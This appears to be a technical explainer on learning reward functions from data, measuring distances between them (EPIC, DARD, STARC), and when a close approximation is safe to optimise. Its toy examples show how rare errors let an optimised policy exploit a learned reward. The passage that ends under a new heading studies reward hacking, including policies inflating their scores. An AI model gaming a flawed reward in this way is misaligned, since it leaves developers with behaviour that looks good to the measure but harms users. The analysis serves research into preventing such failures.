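# Data-weighted distances between reward functions and when a close approximation is safe to optimise

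## Learning a reward function from data and then optimising it

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program infers from data how good different outcomes are, instead of following a scoring rule written by hand. It belongs to reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and a reward function sets how much each action earns. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) observes that for many real tasks it is very difficult to specify by hand a reward function that never encourages unwanted behaviour. Engineers therefore gather evidence of what people want, such as expert demonstrations or comparisons between two attempts at a task, and fit a reward function to it.

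The learned reward $\hat R$, which is fitted to data, only approximates the true reward $R$, which scores what people actually want. $\hat R$ can match $R$ closely on average and still be badly wrong about a few rare cases, and a search for the highest score tends to find those cases. How close must $\hat R$ be to $R$, and by what measure, before it is safe to optimise?

### Fitting, then optimising

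The best-known form of reward learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to turn a raw language model into a helpful assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard procedure, which starts with supervised training on good answers and continues with two main steps.

In the first step, people look at a prompt $x$ and two candidate answers and mark the one they prefer. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference in true reward:

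$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

An answer that scores 0.5 higher than another wins about 62% of the time, and one that scores 2 higher wins about 88% of the time. Fitting means choosing the $\hat R$ that makes the recorded preferences most probable. In practice, engineers take a pretrained language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and train the whole model on the comparisons. Because the formula uses only differences between scores, adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine where zero lies. If people give numerical scores instead, the fit is an ordinary regression and the zero point is determined.

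*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyses a set-up in which prompts come from a fixed distribution, existing models write several answers to each, and a human labeller ranks them. The data distribution, $D$, is the probability of each prompt-answer pair appearing in this process. It depends on which prompts were collected and which models answered them, and it need not match the distribution of answers that a later, better-trained model will give.

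The second step freezes $\hat R$ and trains a policy, here the language model, to produce answers with high learned reward. Most systems add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, normally the model as it was before this step. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy may drift too far and exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving.

### Return, visitation and regret

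The general setting for all this is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of reaching each next state from each state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less:

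$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps ahead counts about 35% as much as an immediate reward of the same size. An optimal policy is one with the highest return.

It helps to separate where a policy goes from what it earns there. The visitation distribution does the first job. It is the share of discounted time that the policy spends at each state-action pair:

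$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s, a_t = a \mid \pi).$$

The weights $1, \gamma, \gamma^2, \dots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the factor $(1-\gamma)$ makes the shares sum to one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) works out a small example in which a machine's owner must decide when to replace the engine. Under the best policy, a machine that starts in the good state spends 0.6897 of its discounted time there and 0.3103 in the other state. Without discounting, the shares would be two thirds and one third, so discounting shifts them slightly towards the starting state.

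Now take the sum that defines the return and gather together all the terms that belong to the same state-action pair. The result is

$$J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\, R(s,a).$$

Return is visitation times reward, summed over pairs. (Skalse and colleagues write the same identity with visit totals that they do not rescale to sum to one, so the factor in front disappears.) The formula has a consequence that matters for everything later. For a fixed policy, the gap between its return under $\hat R$ and its return under $R$ is

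$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\,\big(\hat R(s,a) - R(s,a)\big).$$

An error at some pair therefore distorts a policy's apparent return in proportion to how often that policy visits the pair, regardless of how often the pair appeared in the training data.

Regret measures the damage. If training on $\hat R$ yields a policy $\hat\pi$, its regret is

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi),$$

with both returns under the true reward. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, write the same gap as a difference between two sums of reward times visitation, leaving out the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$. It is zero exactly when $\hat\pi$ is optimal for $R$. A raw regret figure means little without knowing the scale of the rewards, so Skalse and colleagues compare it with the whole range from the worst achievable return to the best.

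### A language model as the one-step case

For language models most of this machinery collapses. Treat the prompt as the state and the complete answer as a single action, after which the episode ends. Zhu and colleagues call this a contextual bandit, meaning a decision process with only one step. Visitation is then just the chance of seeing the prompt, $\rho(x)$, times the chance of giving the answer, and the return is

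$$J(\pi) = \sum_x \rho(x) \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, R(x,y).$$

This is the general formula with $\gamma$ set to 0.

One could instead treat each token, the word or word-fragment that the model writes next, as a separate action, with the text so far as the state. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook by Nathan Lambert, compares the two views and explains that discounting loses its importance even in the token-level view because the reward model scores the entire response. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that the usual token-level formulation is effectively a contextual bandit, since the reward arrives only once the answer is complete. That seems right for single answers. It fits less well for a model that browses or edits files over many turns, because the environment changes between turns, so the general definitions are safer for such a model.

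The one-step view reduces the number of time steps to one but greatly increases the number of possible actions. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) lists the action space as infinite when a whole response counts as one action. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) note in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a language model's final layer gives every possible response a probability above zero. If that model supplied the training responses, every response also has a probability above zero under $D$, a condition called positive coverage. For nearly all responses, though, that probability is so small that no dataset of realistic size will contain them.

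### One prompt and three answers

A toy case shows how the pieces fit together. There is one prompt and there are three possible answers.

| Answer | Probability under $D$ | True reward $R$ | Learned reward $\hat R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.39 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.01 | −1 | 1.1 |

The learned reward is exact on answers A and B, which make up 99% of the data. It is 2.1 too high on C, a bad answer that makes up the other 1%, so the average error over the data is only 0.021.

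A greedy policy, which always gives the answer with the highest learned reward, picks C every time and gets a true return of −1. The best available return is 1, from always answering A, so the regret is 2. This is the largest possible regret, because −1 is also the worst possible return.

The training run would look like a success to the developer. A policy that answers in the same proportions as the data has an average learned reward of 0.806 and an average true reward of 0.785, so the two are close at the start. By the end, the learned reward has risen to 1.1 while the true reward has fallen to −1. A slightly lower learned reward for C would have prevented this: if $\hat R$ had given C a score of 0.9, the error on C would still have been large, at 1.9, but the greedy policy would have picked A and the regret would have been zero.

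Real training is rarely fully greedy, because it penalises departures from the reference policy. Liu and colleagues give the exact solution of the penalised problem, in which each answer's probability is proportional to its reference probability times $\exp(\hat R/\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference policy answers in the proportions of $D$. With $\tau = 0.1$, the trained policy gives C about 4% of the time, four times as often as the reference policy does. With $\tau = 0.02$, it gives C about 71% of the time. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the trained policy approaches the greedy policy.

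### What a held-out test set measures

The standard check on a learned reward is to fit $\hat R$ on some of the labelled examples and count how often it agrees with the labels on the rest. This guards against memorising the training examples but not against the failure above, because the test examples also come from $D$.

In the three-answer example, suppose we test $\hat R$ by drawing pairs of different answers in the proportions of $D$ and checking whether it ranks them correctly. It ranks A and B correctly but gets every pair containing C wrong. Pairs of A and B make up 96% of the draws, so the measured accuracy is 96%, even though the greedy policy produces only C. A test set of 100 single answers would have a 37% chance of containing no C. A larger test set would eventually reveal the error on C, but overall accuracy would still settle at 96%, high enough to make the error easy to overlook.

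Skalse and colleagues point out that a test set can only guarantee accuracy on a given data distribution, and optimising the reward necessarily shifts the distribution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, calls this mismatch the reward-model generalisation gap, which is the difference between how well the model predicts preferences on its training distribution and how well it predicts them on the optimised policy's answers.

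One can measure how far the policy has moved. In control tasks the data usually come from running an earlier policy, so $D$ is itself a visitation distribution. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) divides the new policy's visitation by the old one's at each state-action pair. The largest of these ratios is the coverage ratio. In the three-answer case it is $1/0.01 = 100$, because the greedy policy always gives C, which makes up 1% of the data. The error on C therefore counts a hundred times as much under the greedy policy as it does in the data. The ratio is undefined for any pair that is absent from the data. Asadulaev and colleagues set it to zero there, so that their estimates don't rely on anything outside the data.

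More data from the same source does not always help. Ackermann and colleagues consider a reward model that is too simple to represent human preferences exactly. Given unlimited comparisons from the starting policy, training finds the model that fits best on that policy's answers, which is generally not the one that fits best on a later policy's answers. If the reward model could represent the true preferences exactly and the data covered everything, the same model would be best for both. Their toy example has one state, a two-dimensional action, a bumpy true reward and a reward model with four hidden units. The reward model starts out accurate on the policy's own samples, but its accuracy drops quickly as the policy changes, and the true reward rises and then falls.

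Evidence from full-sized language models is broadly consistent with this, with some complications. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a fixed test of 1,865 prompts, and compared reward models' scores on it with how useful the models proved to be. Across 113 reward models, scores had a correlation of 0.87 with performance at choosing the best of 16 answers from one unchanging model. Scores were a poor guide to the results of training a policy. They identified the weakest reward models, but above a middling score the trained policies were generally about equally good. Some high-scoring reward models nevertheless gave bad results when they were built from a different base model than the policy or had been trained on different prompts. The two results may differ partly because training can move a policy's answers far from those of the original model, whereas choosing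 among 16 samples cannot.

A reward model's accuracy on a test set also reveals little about whether a policy will exploit it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), which covers clinical counselling and creative writing, retrained a reward model on the behaviours that policies had used to inflate their scores. Test accuracy went from 78.48% to 78.61%, and the retrained model still did not prevent the exploitation.

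However, a shift in distribution does not always do harm. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports measurements of a learned reward on the policy's own answers as they changed during training, with 25,600 answers per run. Over 100 training steps, the learned reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy, and the gap did not widen. The run was short, and the policy was small, with 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers could also check every answer against a key, which does not exist for most tasks that call for a learned reward.

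## How a distance between reward functions is weighted by data

The average error of 0.021 in the three-answer example is one of a family of distances that weight the error at each state-action pair by the pair's probability under $D$. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, define the family for any power $p \ge 1$. For a reward that depends only on the state and the action, it is

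$$d_{p,D}(R,\hat R) = \Big(\sum_{s,a} D(s,a)\,\big|\hat R(s,a) - R(s,a)\big|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

Setting $p=1$ gives the mean absolute error and $p=2$ gives the root-mean-square error, whose square is what an ordinary regression on numerical scores minimises. In the example, the only error is the 2.1 on answer C, so

$$d_{1,D} = 0.01 \times 2.1 = 0.021, \qquad d_{2,D} = \sqrt{0.01 \times 2.1^2} = 0.1 \times 2.1 = 0.21.$$

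The second figure is ten times the first because a lone error is weighted by $\sqrt{D}$ instead of $D$. For an answer that makes up a millionth of the data, the weight would be a thousandth instead of a millionth. Squaring therefore discounts rare errors less, but still discounts them. As $p$ grows, the distance approaches the largest error on any pair that occurs in the data, here 2.1.

### Pairs that never occur

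Now suppose C never appears in the data, so A has probability 0.6 and B has 0.4. Both distances fall to zero, whatever score $\hat R$ gives to C. The reward functions still differ, and a greedy policy trained on $\hat R$ still answers C every time.

A metric is a function $d$ that is never negative and satisfies four conditions: $d(x,x)=0$; $d(x,y)=d(y,x)$; the triangle inequality $d(x,z) \le d(x,y)+d(y,z)$; and $d(x,y)=0$ only if $x=y$. A pseudometric satisfies the first three, but the distance between two different things may be zero.

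If querying the true reward takes a lot of resources, Gleave and colleagues suggest querying it enough to build a stand-in $R_P$ within a distance $\epsilon$ of it. Every later candidate $\hat R$ can then be compared with $R_P$ instead, because by the triangle inequality, the distance from $\hat R$ to the true reward is at most the distance from $\hat R$ to $R_P$ plus $\epsilon$.

The same distinction applies to the size of a single function. Write $v = \hat R - R$ for the error. Its weighted $L_2$ size is

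$$\|v\|_{2,D} = \sqrt{\sum_{s,a} D(s,a)\,v(s,a)^2},$$

which is the ordinary Euclidean length of $v$ after multiplying each entry by $\sqrt{D(s,a)}$. To be a norm, a measure of size must scale with the function, obey a triangle inequality and equal zero only for the function that is zero everywhere. The first two conditions hold for any $D$. The third is more demanding: a weighted sum of squares is zero when $v$ is zero wherever $D$ is positive, and it puts no limit on $v$ elsewhere. The weighted $L_2$ size is therefore a true norm exactly when $D$ is positive at every pair. Otherwise it is only a semi-norm, meaning that some non-zero errors have size zero.

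Positive coverage also puts a ceiling on each separate error, since no single term can exceed the whole sum:

$$|v(s,a)| \le \frac{\|v\|_{2,D}}{\sqrt{D(s,a)}} \le \frac{\|v\|_{2,D}}{\sqrt{D_{\min}}}.$$

With $\|v\|_{2,D} = 0.21$ and $D_{\min} = 0.01$, the ceiling is 2.1, which is exactly the error on C. If the rarest answer had a probability of $10^{-12}$, the same distance would allow an error as large as 210,000.

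### Why raw error misleads even with full coverage

When the data has full coverage, the distance is zero only if $\hat R$ and $R$ are identical. That standard is too strict for judging a learned reward, because many reward functions lead to the same behaviour.

Doubling every reward doubles every policy's return, so the policies keep the same order. Yet in the three-answer example, the mean absolute error between $R$ and $2R$ is 0.805, about 38 times the 0.021 between $R$ and the $\hat R$ that causes the largest possible regret. Conversely, as Skalse and colleagues point out, a tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank all policies in opposite orders. In the example, the distance between $0.01R$ and $-0.01R$ is 0.016, but the best answer under one is the worst under the other. Every answer in the example has positive probability, so better coverage would not help.

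Potential shaping, a less obvious case, adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. After discounting, the potential added on arriving in a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it. Over an infinite trajectory only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which depends on the starting state and not on the policy. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, and the best policies stay the best. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward is a special case, with $\Phi = c/(\gamma-1)$ everywhere.

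*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example with three states. An agent in $s_0$ can go straight to $s_2$ or pass through $s_1$ first. If the reward for the step into $s_1$ rises by $\gamma x$ and the reward for the step out of it falls by $x$, the value of the detour stays the same. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $x = 100$, the rewards change by 90 and $-100$, and the detour's value changes by $90 - 0.9 \times 100 = 0$. The cancellation depends on the discount factor. With the same reward changes, an agent with $\gamma = 0.8$ would find the detour worth 10 more than before, and might change its route.

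Gleave and colleagues combine the two changes into a definition. Write $F_\Phi$ for the amount that shaping with a potential $\Phi$ adds to each transition. Two reward functions $R_A$ and $R_B$ are equivalent if, for some positive $\lambda$ and some $\Phi$,

$$R_B = \lambda R_A + F_\Phi.$$

Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies for any starting states and any transition probabilities (the dynamics). For a language model that gives a single answer, $\gamma$ is 0, so shaping adds a separate constant for each prompt, which doesn't change which answer is best.

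One could repair the raw distance by measuring from $\hat R$ to the nearest reward equivalent to $R$. If both rewards may vary, the distance is always zero, because any reward can be scaled towards zero. Gleave and colleagues therefore vary only one of them and divide by the other's distance from the zero reward. The result need not be symmetric, so it is not a pseudometric, and approximating it outside small problems requires a numerical search. They also try correlating the total returns of sampled episodes under the two rewards. This fails when episodes start in different states, because shaping then adds a different amount to each return.

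### EPIC: canonical shaping and correlation

Gleave and colleagues' main proposal, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), replaces reward functions with standard representatives of their equivalence classes before comparing them. It has two steps.

The first step removes shaping. Choose a distribution over states and another over actions. Let $m(s)$ be the average reward for leaving state $s$ when the action and the next state are drawn at random from these distributions, and let $\bar m$ be the average of $m$ over states. The canonically shaped reward is

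$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma m(s') - m(s) - \gamma \bar m.$$

This is $R$ shaped with $m$ as the potential and then shifted by a constant. Shaping $R$ beforehand with a potential $\Phi$ lowers $m(s)$ by $\Phi(s)$, apart from a constant. The terms $\gamma m(s')$ and $-m(s)$ then cancel the shaping, and $\gamma\bar m$ cancels the remaining constants. All rewards that differ only by shaping therefore have the same canonical form. However, the averages spread an error at one transition to others, in proportion to the probabilities of its action and next state, so Gleave and colleagues advise choosing broad distributions.

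The second step removes scale. Draw transitions from a coverage distribution, which plays the role of $D$, and compute the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards. The EPIC distance is

$$d_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Positive rescaling does not change a correlation, so the distance between equivalent rewards is 0.

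EPIC is still a data-weighted $L_2$ distance, only between standardised rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove that

$$d_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2) = \frac12 \left\| \frac{C(R_1)}{\|C(R_1)\|_{2,D}} - \frac{C(R_2)}{\|C(R_2)\|_{2,D}} \right\|_{2,D}.$$

When both canonical rewards average zero under $D$, their correlation is the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between them, measured with the data weights. If both are scaled to length 1, the distance between them is $\sqrt{2-2\cos\theta}$, which is twice the EPIC distance. The averages are certain to be zero only if the coverage distribution is the one used for the canonical shaping, where the current state, the action and the next state are independent. Real experience doesn't meet this condition, because the next state depends on the current one. With any other coverage distribution, the formula needs an extra step that subtracts each canonical reward's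 mean.

In the three-answer example, canonical shaping only subtracts a constant, so EPIC reduces to the correlation between the two lists of scores. The table compares EPIC with the raw distances.

| Rewards compared | Harm from optimising the second | $d_{1,D}$ | $d_{2,D}$ | EPIC, coverage $D$ | EPIC, uniform coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $R$ and $2R$ | None | 0.805 | 0.841 | 0 | 0 |
| $0.01R$ and $-0.01R$ | Largest possible | 0.016 | 0.017 | 1 | 1 |
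| $R$ and $\hat R$ | Largest possible | 0.021 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.84 |

EPIC handles the first two rows correctly. In the third, the result depends on the coverage distribution. If all three answers count equally, the distance is 0.84, which is larger than the distance between uncorrelated rewards. Weighted by the data, it is 0.37. If C made up only one answer in ten thousand and B made up the difference, it would be 0.04. Standardising the rewards removes the harmless differences between them, but an error still adds less to the distance the rarer it is. If $D$ gives C no weight, C's score has no effect on the distance. Gleave and colleagues warn of the same problem for states that are in neither the coverage distribution nor the state distribution.

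### DARD: avoiding impossible transitions

EPIC's averages treat every state as a possible successor of every other state, even when no action connects the two. Gleave and colleagues intend this because a transition that is impossible in training may become possible after deployment, and they want the distance to remain valid after such a change.

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, object that a learned reward is unreliable on such transitions. For example, a household robot's reward model would probably give an arbitrary score to a transition in which the robot teleports across a room, because nothing similar appeared in training. These scores then enter the averages and distort the comparison everywhere else.

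Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a transition model, which may itself be learned, to draw successors that can actually occur. The transformed reward is

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big],$$

where $A$ is a random action, $S'$ is a state that can follow $s$, and $S''$ is a state that can follow $s'$. The second step is the same Pearson distance as in EPIC. DARD suits a setting where the physics will not change much between training and use.

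The last term can still require rewards for impossible transitions, as Wulfe and colleagues acknowledge. It uses the reward for moving from $S'$ to $S''$, but $S''$ follows $s'$, not $S'$. For example, if an agent that moves one step left or right along a line goes from position 1 to position 2, $S'$ may be 0 and $S''$ may be 3, but the agent cannot move from 0 to 3 in one step. Wulfe and colleagues regard the resulting errors as slight because these jumps are much closer to real transitions than EPIC's are.

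Skalse and colleagues find a more basic fault in the same term. Because it depends on $s$ and $s'$ jointly, while a potential depends on only one state, the transformed reward is generally not a shaped version of the original. It is unclear whether the two rewards rank policies in the same order, and applying the transformation twice can give a different result from applying it once.

Skalse and colleagues also construct a case in which impossible transitions affect the DARD distance. Three states follow one another in a fixed cycle whatever the agent does, and two rewards are zero on every possible transition but differ on the impossible ones. All policies earn the same under both rewards, yet the DARD distance between them is above zero. This example depends on how transitions are sampled for the correlation. Skalse and colleagues draw the current and next state independently, while Wulfe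 and colleagues allow any coverage distribution over transitions. If that distribution contains only possible transitions, both transformed rewards are zero throughout and the correlation is undefined.

### STARC: canonicalise, normalise, measure

Skalse and colleagues instead ask when two rewards rank all policies in the same order, not merely when they agree on the best one. Rescaling and shaping preserve the order, and so does what they call $S'$-redistribution, which moves reward between possible next states while keeping the average fixed. For example, if an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, a reward of 1 in either state has the same expected value as a reward of 2 in the first and 0 in the second, so replacing one with the other changes no policy's return. For given dynamics, two rewards rank policies in the same order if and only if they differ by some combination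 of these three changes.

Their family of distances, STARC (short for Standardised Reward Comparison), has three steps.

1. Canonicalise. A linear function $c$ maps all rewards that differ by shaping and redistribution to a single representative, which itself differs from the original only in those ways.
2. Normalise. Divide $c(R)$ by its size under some norm, unless that size is zero. This removes scale.
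3. Measure the distance between the two results, with any metric that stays within constant factors of a norm.

One way to canonicalise uses the value function $V^\pi(s)$, the return that a fixed policy $\pi$ expects from state $s$:

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big],$$

where $S'$ follows the real dynamics. The result is the amount by which taking action $a$ once beats following $\pi$ straight away. The policy need not be a good one, and choosing actions at random will do. Another way is to pick the representative with the smallest $L_2$ norm. Skalse and Abate use this version and halve the final distance so that it runs from 0, for identical rankings, to 1, for opposite ones. A reward under which all policies earn the same is at distance 0.5 from any other kind. They also give a value of about 0.5 for rewards at right angles to each other,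 but their own formula gives about 0.71.

In the three-answer example, this last version gives 0.84, the same as EPIC with uniform coverage. The data distribution doesn't affect this value because STARC is defined in terms of the environment, not a dataset. Using a $D$-weighted norm in the second and third steps makes the distance depend on $D$, and the result is still a STARC metric if $D$ has positive coverage.

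### Should a distance depend on the dynamics?

EPIC removes differences due to shaping and scale but not those due to redistribution. Skalse and Abate prove that, from any starting reward, redistribution alone can produce two rewards whose EPIC distance is arbitrarily close to the maximum of 1, even though both rank every policy in the same order.

Gleave and colleagues, who designed EPIC, reasonably reply that two rewards may agree under one set of dynamics and conflict under another. They give an example on a small grid, where two rewards have the same optimal policy if moves always succeed. If the agent may slip, one reward makes it worth taking a longer route to avoid a penalised fall, and the other does not. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27.

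Skalse and Abate give a sharper example, though they use it for another purpose. On a slippery grid, choosing "right" moves the agent right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves. Another could give $-1$ for moving straight right and 2 for either diagonal, which also averages 1. If each function gives leftward moves the same values with opposite signs, the two are interchangeable on the slippery grid. If the grid stops being slippery, the best policy goes right under the first function and left under the second. A STARC distance between them is 0 on the slippery grid and 1 on the other, while the EPIC distance is the same on both. The STARC distance is therefore informative only if it is computed with the dynamics of the environment where the policy will run.

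The reply does not cover every case. Skalse and colleagues construct two reward functions that rank policies identically under all dynamics but have a nonzero EPIC distance. Both reward only taking action $a_1$ in state $s_1$. The first gives 1 if the agent stays in $s_1$ and a tiny amount if it moves to $s_2$, and the second does the reverse. Whatever the chances of staying or moving, each ranks policies by how often they take $a_1$ in $s_1$. With two states, two actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and uniform distributions, the EPIC distance is about 0.77. A large EPIC distance is therefore weak evidence that a learned reward is bad.

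STARC is the better-founded choice when the final dynamics can be known or sampled. EPIC remains useful when neither is possible. Both distances also bound regret under certain conditions. For a language model that gives one answer to one prompt, the reward does not depend on a next state, so there is nothing to redistribute and the disagreement disappears.

### Errors that comparisons cannot reveal

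All these distances use the rewards' values, whereas human feedback often consists of choices between two answers. Zhu and colleagues define a measure that fits such data. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(x,y) = \theta \cdot \phi(x,y)$, where the features $\phi$ usually come from a language model without its final layer. Let $\Delta_i$ be the difference between the features of the two answers in comparison $i$, out of $n$ comparisons. The measure is

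$$\|\hat\theta - \theta\|_{\Sigma} = \sqrt{(\hat\theta-\theta)^\top \Sigma\, (\hat\theta-\theta)}, \qquad \Sigma = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \Delta_i \Delta_i^\top.$$

Multiplying this out shows that the measure is the root-mean-square, over the comparisons, of $(\hat\theta-\theta)\cdot\Delta_i$, the error in the predicted gap between two answers' scores. Zhu and colleagues prove that standard fitting makes this measure small as the number of comparisons grows.

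In the three-answer example, suppose the comparisons are between different answers drawn in the proportions of $D$. About 4% of them involve C, and in each of those the gap is wrong by 2.1, so the measure is $\sqrt{0.0406} \times 2.1 \approx 0.42$. It is larger, 0.61, for the harmless change from $R$ to $2R$. Unlike EPIC, this measure depends on scale, because under the Bradley–Terry model the size of a gap determines how often people prefer the better answer.

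The measure is only a semi-norm, because it is zero for any change in $\theta$ that leaves the reward gap between every compared pair of answers unchanged. Zhu and colleagues describe one prompt with two answers whose features are $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. The difference is $(0,1)$, so comparisons give no information about the first weight. This does no harm here, because the first weight changes the rewards of both answers equally.

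Whether a blind spot is harmless depends on which answers people have compared. Suppose each answer has its own score and is a dot in a graph, where two dots are joined if someone has compared those answers. If all the dots for a prompt are connected, directly or through others, the only change in scores that has zero semi-norm is adding the same constant to all of them. Requiring the scores to sum to zero rules this out, so the semi-norm becomes a true norm on the scores that remain. With many prompts, and comparisons only within each prompt, there is one such constant per prompt, and adding these constants is exactly the shaping that leaves the best answers unchanged.

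If the dots for a prompt fall into separate groups, each group can shift on its own. For example, if people compare A with B but never see C, the measure is zero whatever score $\hat R$ gives C, including the 1.1 that makes C the greedy choice. Zhu and colleagues also use a version that replaces $\Sigma$ with $\Sigma + \lambda I$, which adds a small weight $\lambda$ in every direction. This makes the measure a norm but adds no evidence about C.

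Comparisons between whole trajectories reveal even less, because people judge only the difference in total reward. Suppose a learned reward function gives a robot 5 too much reward for entering a room and 5 too little for leaving it. If every recorded trajectory that enters the room also leaves it, the errors cancel in each total and no comparison reveals them. A policy trained on that reward function can then collect the extra 5 by entering and staying.

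## Constructed cases in which rare data hide a large error

The average error can be small even when the data include answers with a large error, if those answers are rare. Suppose $\hat R$ is too high by $b$ on a set of answers that has probability $p$ under $D$, and exact everywhere else. The mean absolute error is $pb$ and the root-mean-square error is $\sqrt{p}\,b$, so both shrink as the answers become rarer. But a policy that gives only those answers has a true reward $b$ lower than its learned reward, however small $p$ is.

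The error on the rare answers only has to be slightly larger than the regret it causes. If the best rare answer has a true reward $\Delta$ below that of the best answer overall, any error $b$ above $\Delta$ gives that rare answer the highest learned reward. The greedy policy then has regret $\Delta$, while the average error can be just over $p\Delta$.

### The same regret at ever smaller distances

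In the three-answer example, C's true reward is 2 lower than A's, and $\hat R$ overestimates it by 2.1. Across the rows of the table, the rewards stay the same while C becomes rarer and B correspondingly more common. The greedy policy has a regret of 2 in every row.

| Share of C in the data | $d_{1,D}$ | $d_{2,D}$ | Pairs ranked correctly | Answers to sample for a 95% chance of seeing C | Penalty $\tau$ at which C is half of all answers |
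|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.021 | 0.21 | 96% | 300 | 0.024 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00021 | 0.021 | 99.96% | 30,000 | 0.011 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0000021 | 0.0021 | 99.9996% | 3,000,000 | 0.0075 |

The last column is for a policy trained with a penalty for leaving the reference policy, which again answers in the proportions of $D$. The penalty protects against very rare answers, because the reference policy hardly ever gives them, but only weakly. The trained policy weights each answer by its reference probability times $\exp(\hat R/\tau)$, so a modest change in $\tau$ can offset a very large change in probability. Between the first row and the last, C becomes 10,000 times rarer and the average error falls by the same factor, but the penalty at which C makes up more than half the answers falls only to about a third of its value in the first row.

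These cases rule out any guarantee based on average error alone. The second row is a counterexample to the claim that an average error of 0.001 is safe, and making C rarer gives a counterexample for any lower limit. The argument depends on choosing $D$ after setting the limit. If C's share is fixed at 1%, the greedy policy cannot choose C unless the average error is at least 0.02.

### A proxy that looks useful until training goes too far

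Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, builds a similar case in which the learned reward has a more realistic flaw. Gans measures true quality by the probability that an output is acceptable. The learned reward is 0.6 times this probability plus 0.4 times a spurious score, which represents a feature that raters happened to reward but that is unrelated to quality. One prompt has three possible outputs.

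| Output | Base probability | True acceptability | Spurious score | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Y | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Z | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Z is the worst output and has the highest learned reward. On the base model's own outputs, the learned reward still looks informative, because its correlation with true acceptability is 0.88. If the three outputs counted equally, the correlation would be exactly zero.

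The base model's expected acceptability is 0.743. Gans proves that if the learned reward were equal to true acceptability, training with the penalty could never lower this figure, however weak the penalty. With the flawed reward, training helps at first because the policy mostly replaces Y with X, and acceptability peaks at about 0.862 when $\tau$ is near 0.035. As the penalty weakens further, Z becomes more common relative to X. Acceptability is 0.784 at $\tau = 0.01$, drops below the base model's level at about $\tau = 0.0083$, and is 0.555 at $\tau = 0.005$, when Z makes up 69% of outputs. As $\tau$ approaches 0, acceptability approaches 0.4, the lowest possible value.

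As written, the case has a mean absolute error of 0.20, which is not small. The learned reward is wrong on all three outputs, and Z contributes only 0.005 of the average. Most of this error is harmless, because multiplying the learned reward by 15/7 and subtracting 3/7 leaves the ranking unchanged and makes the scores of X and Y exactly right. Z then scores 0.943, while its true score is 0.4. The average error falls to 0.011, but the regret of the greedy policy stays at 0.5.

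Gans recommends a stronger penalty when a learned reward may be flawed, which would work here. He also argues that when goals may change, developers should leave the base model unchanged and select among its outputs. That protects against Z only when the number of samples is small. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 samples yields Z 28% of the time, and picking the highest-scoring of 100 yields it 87% of the time.

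### Many rare faults at once

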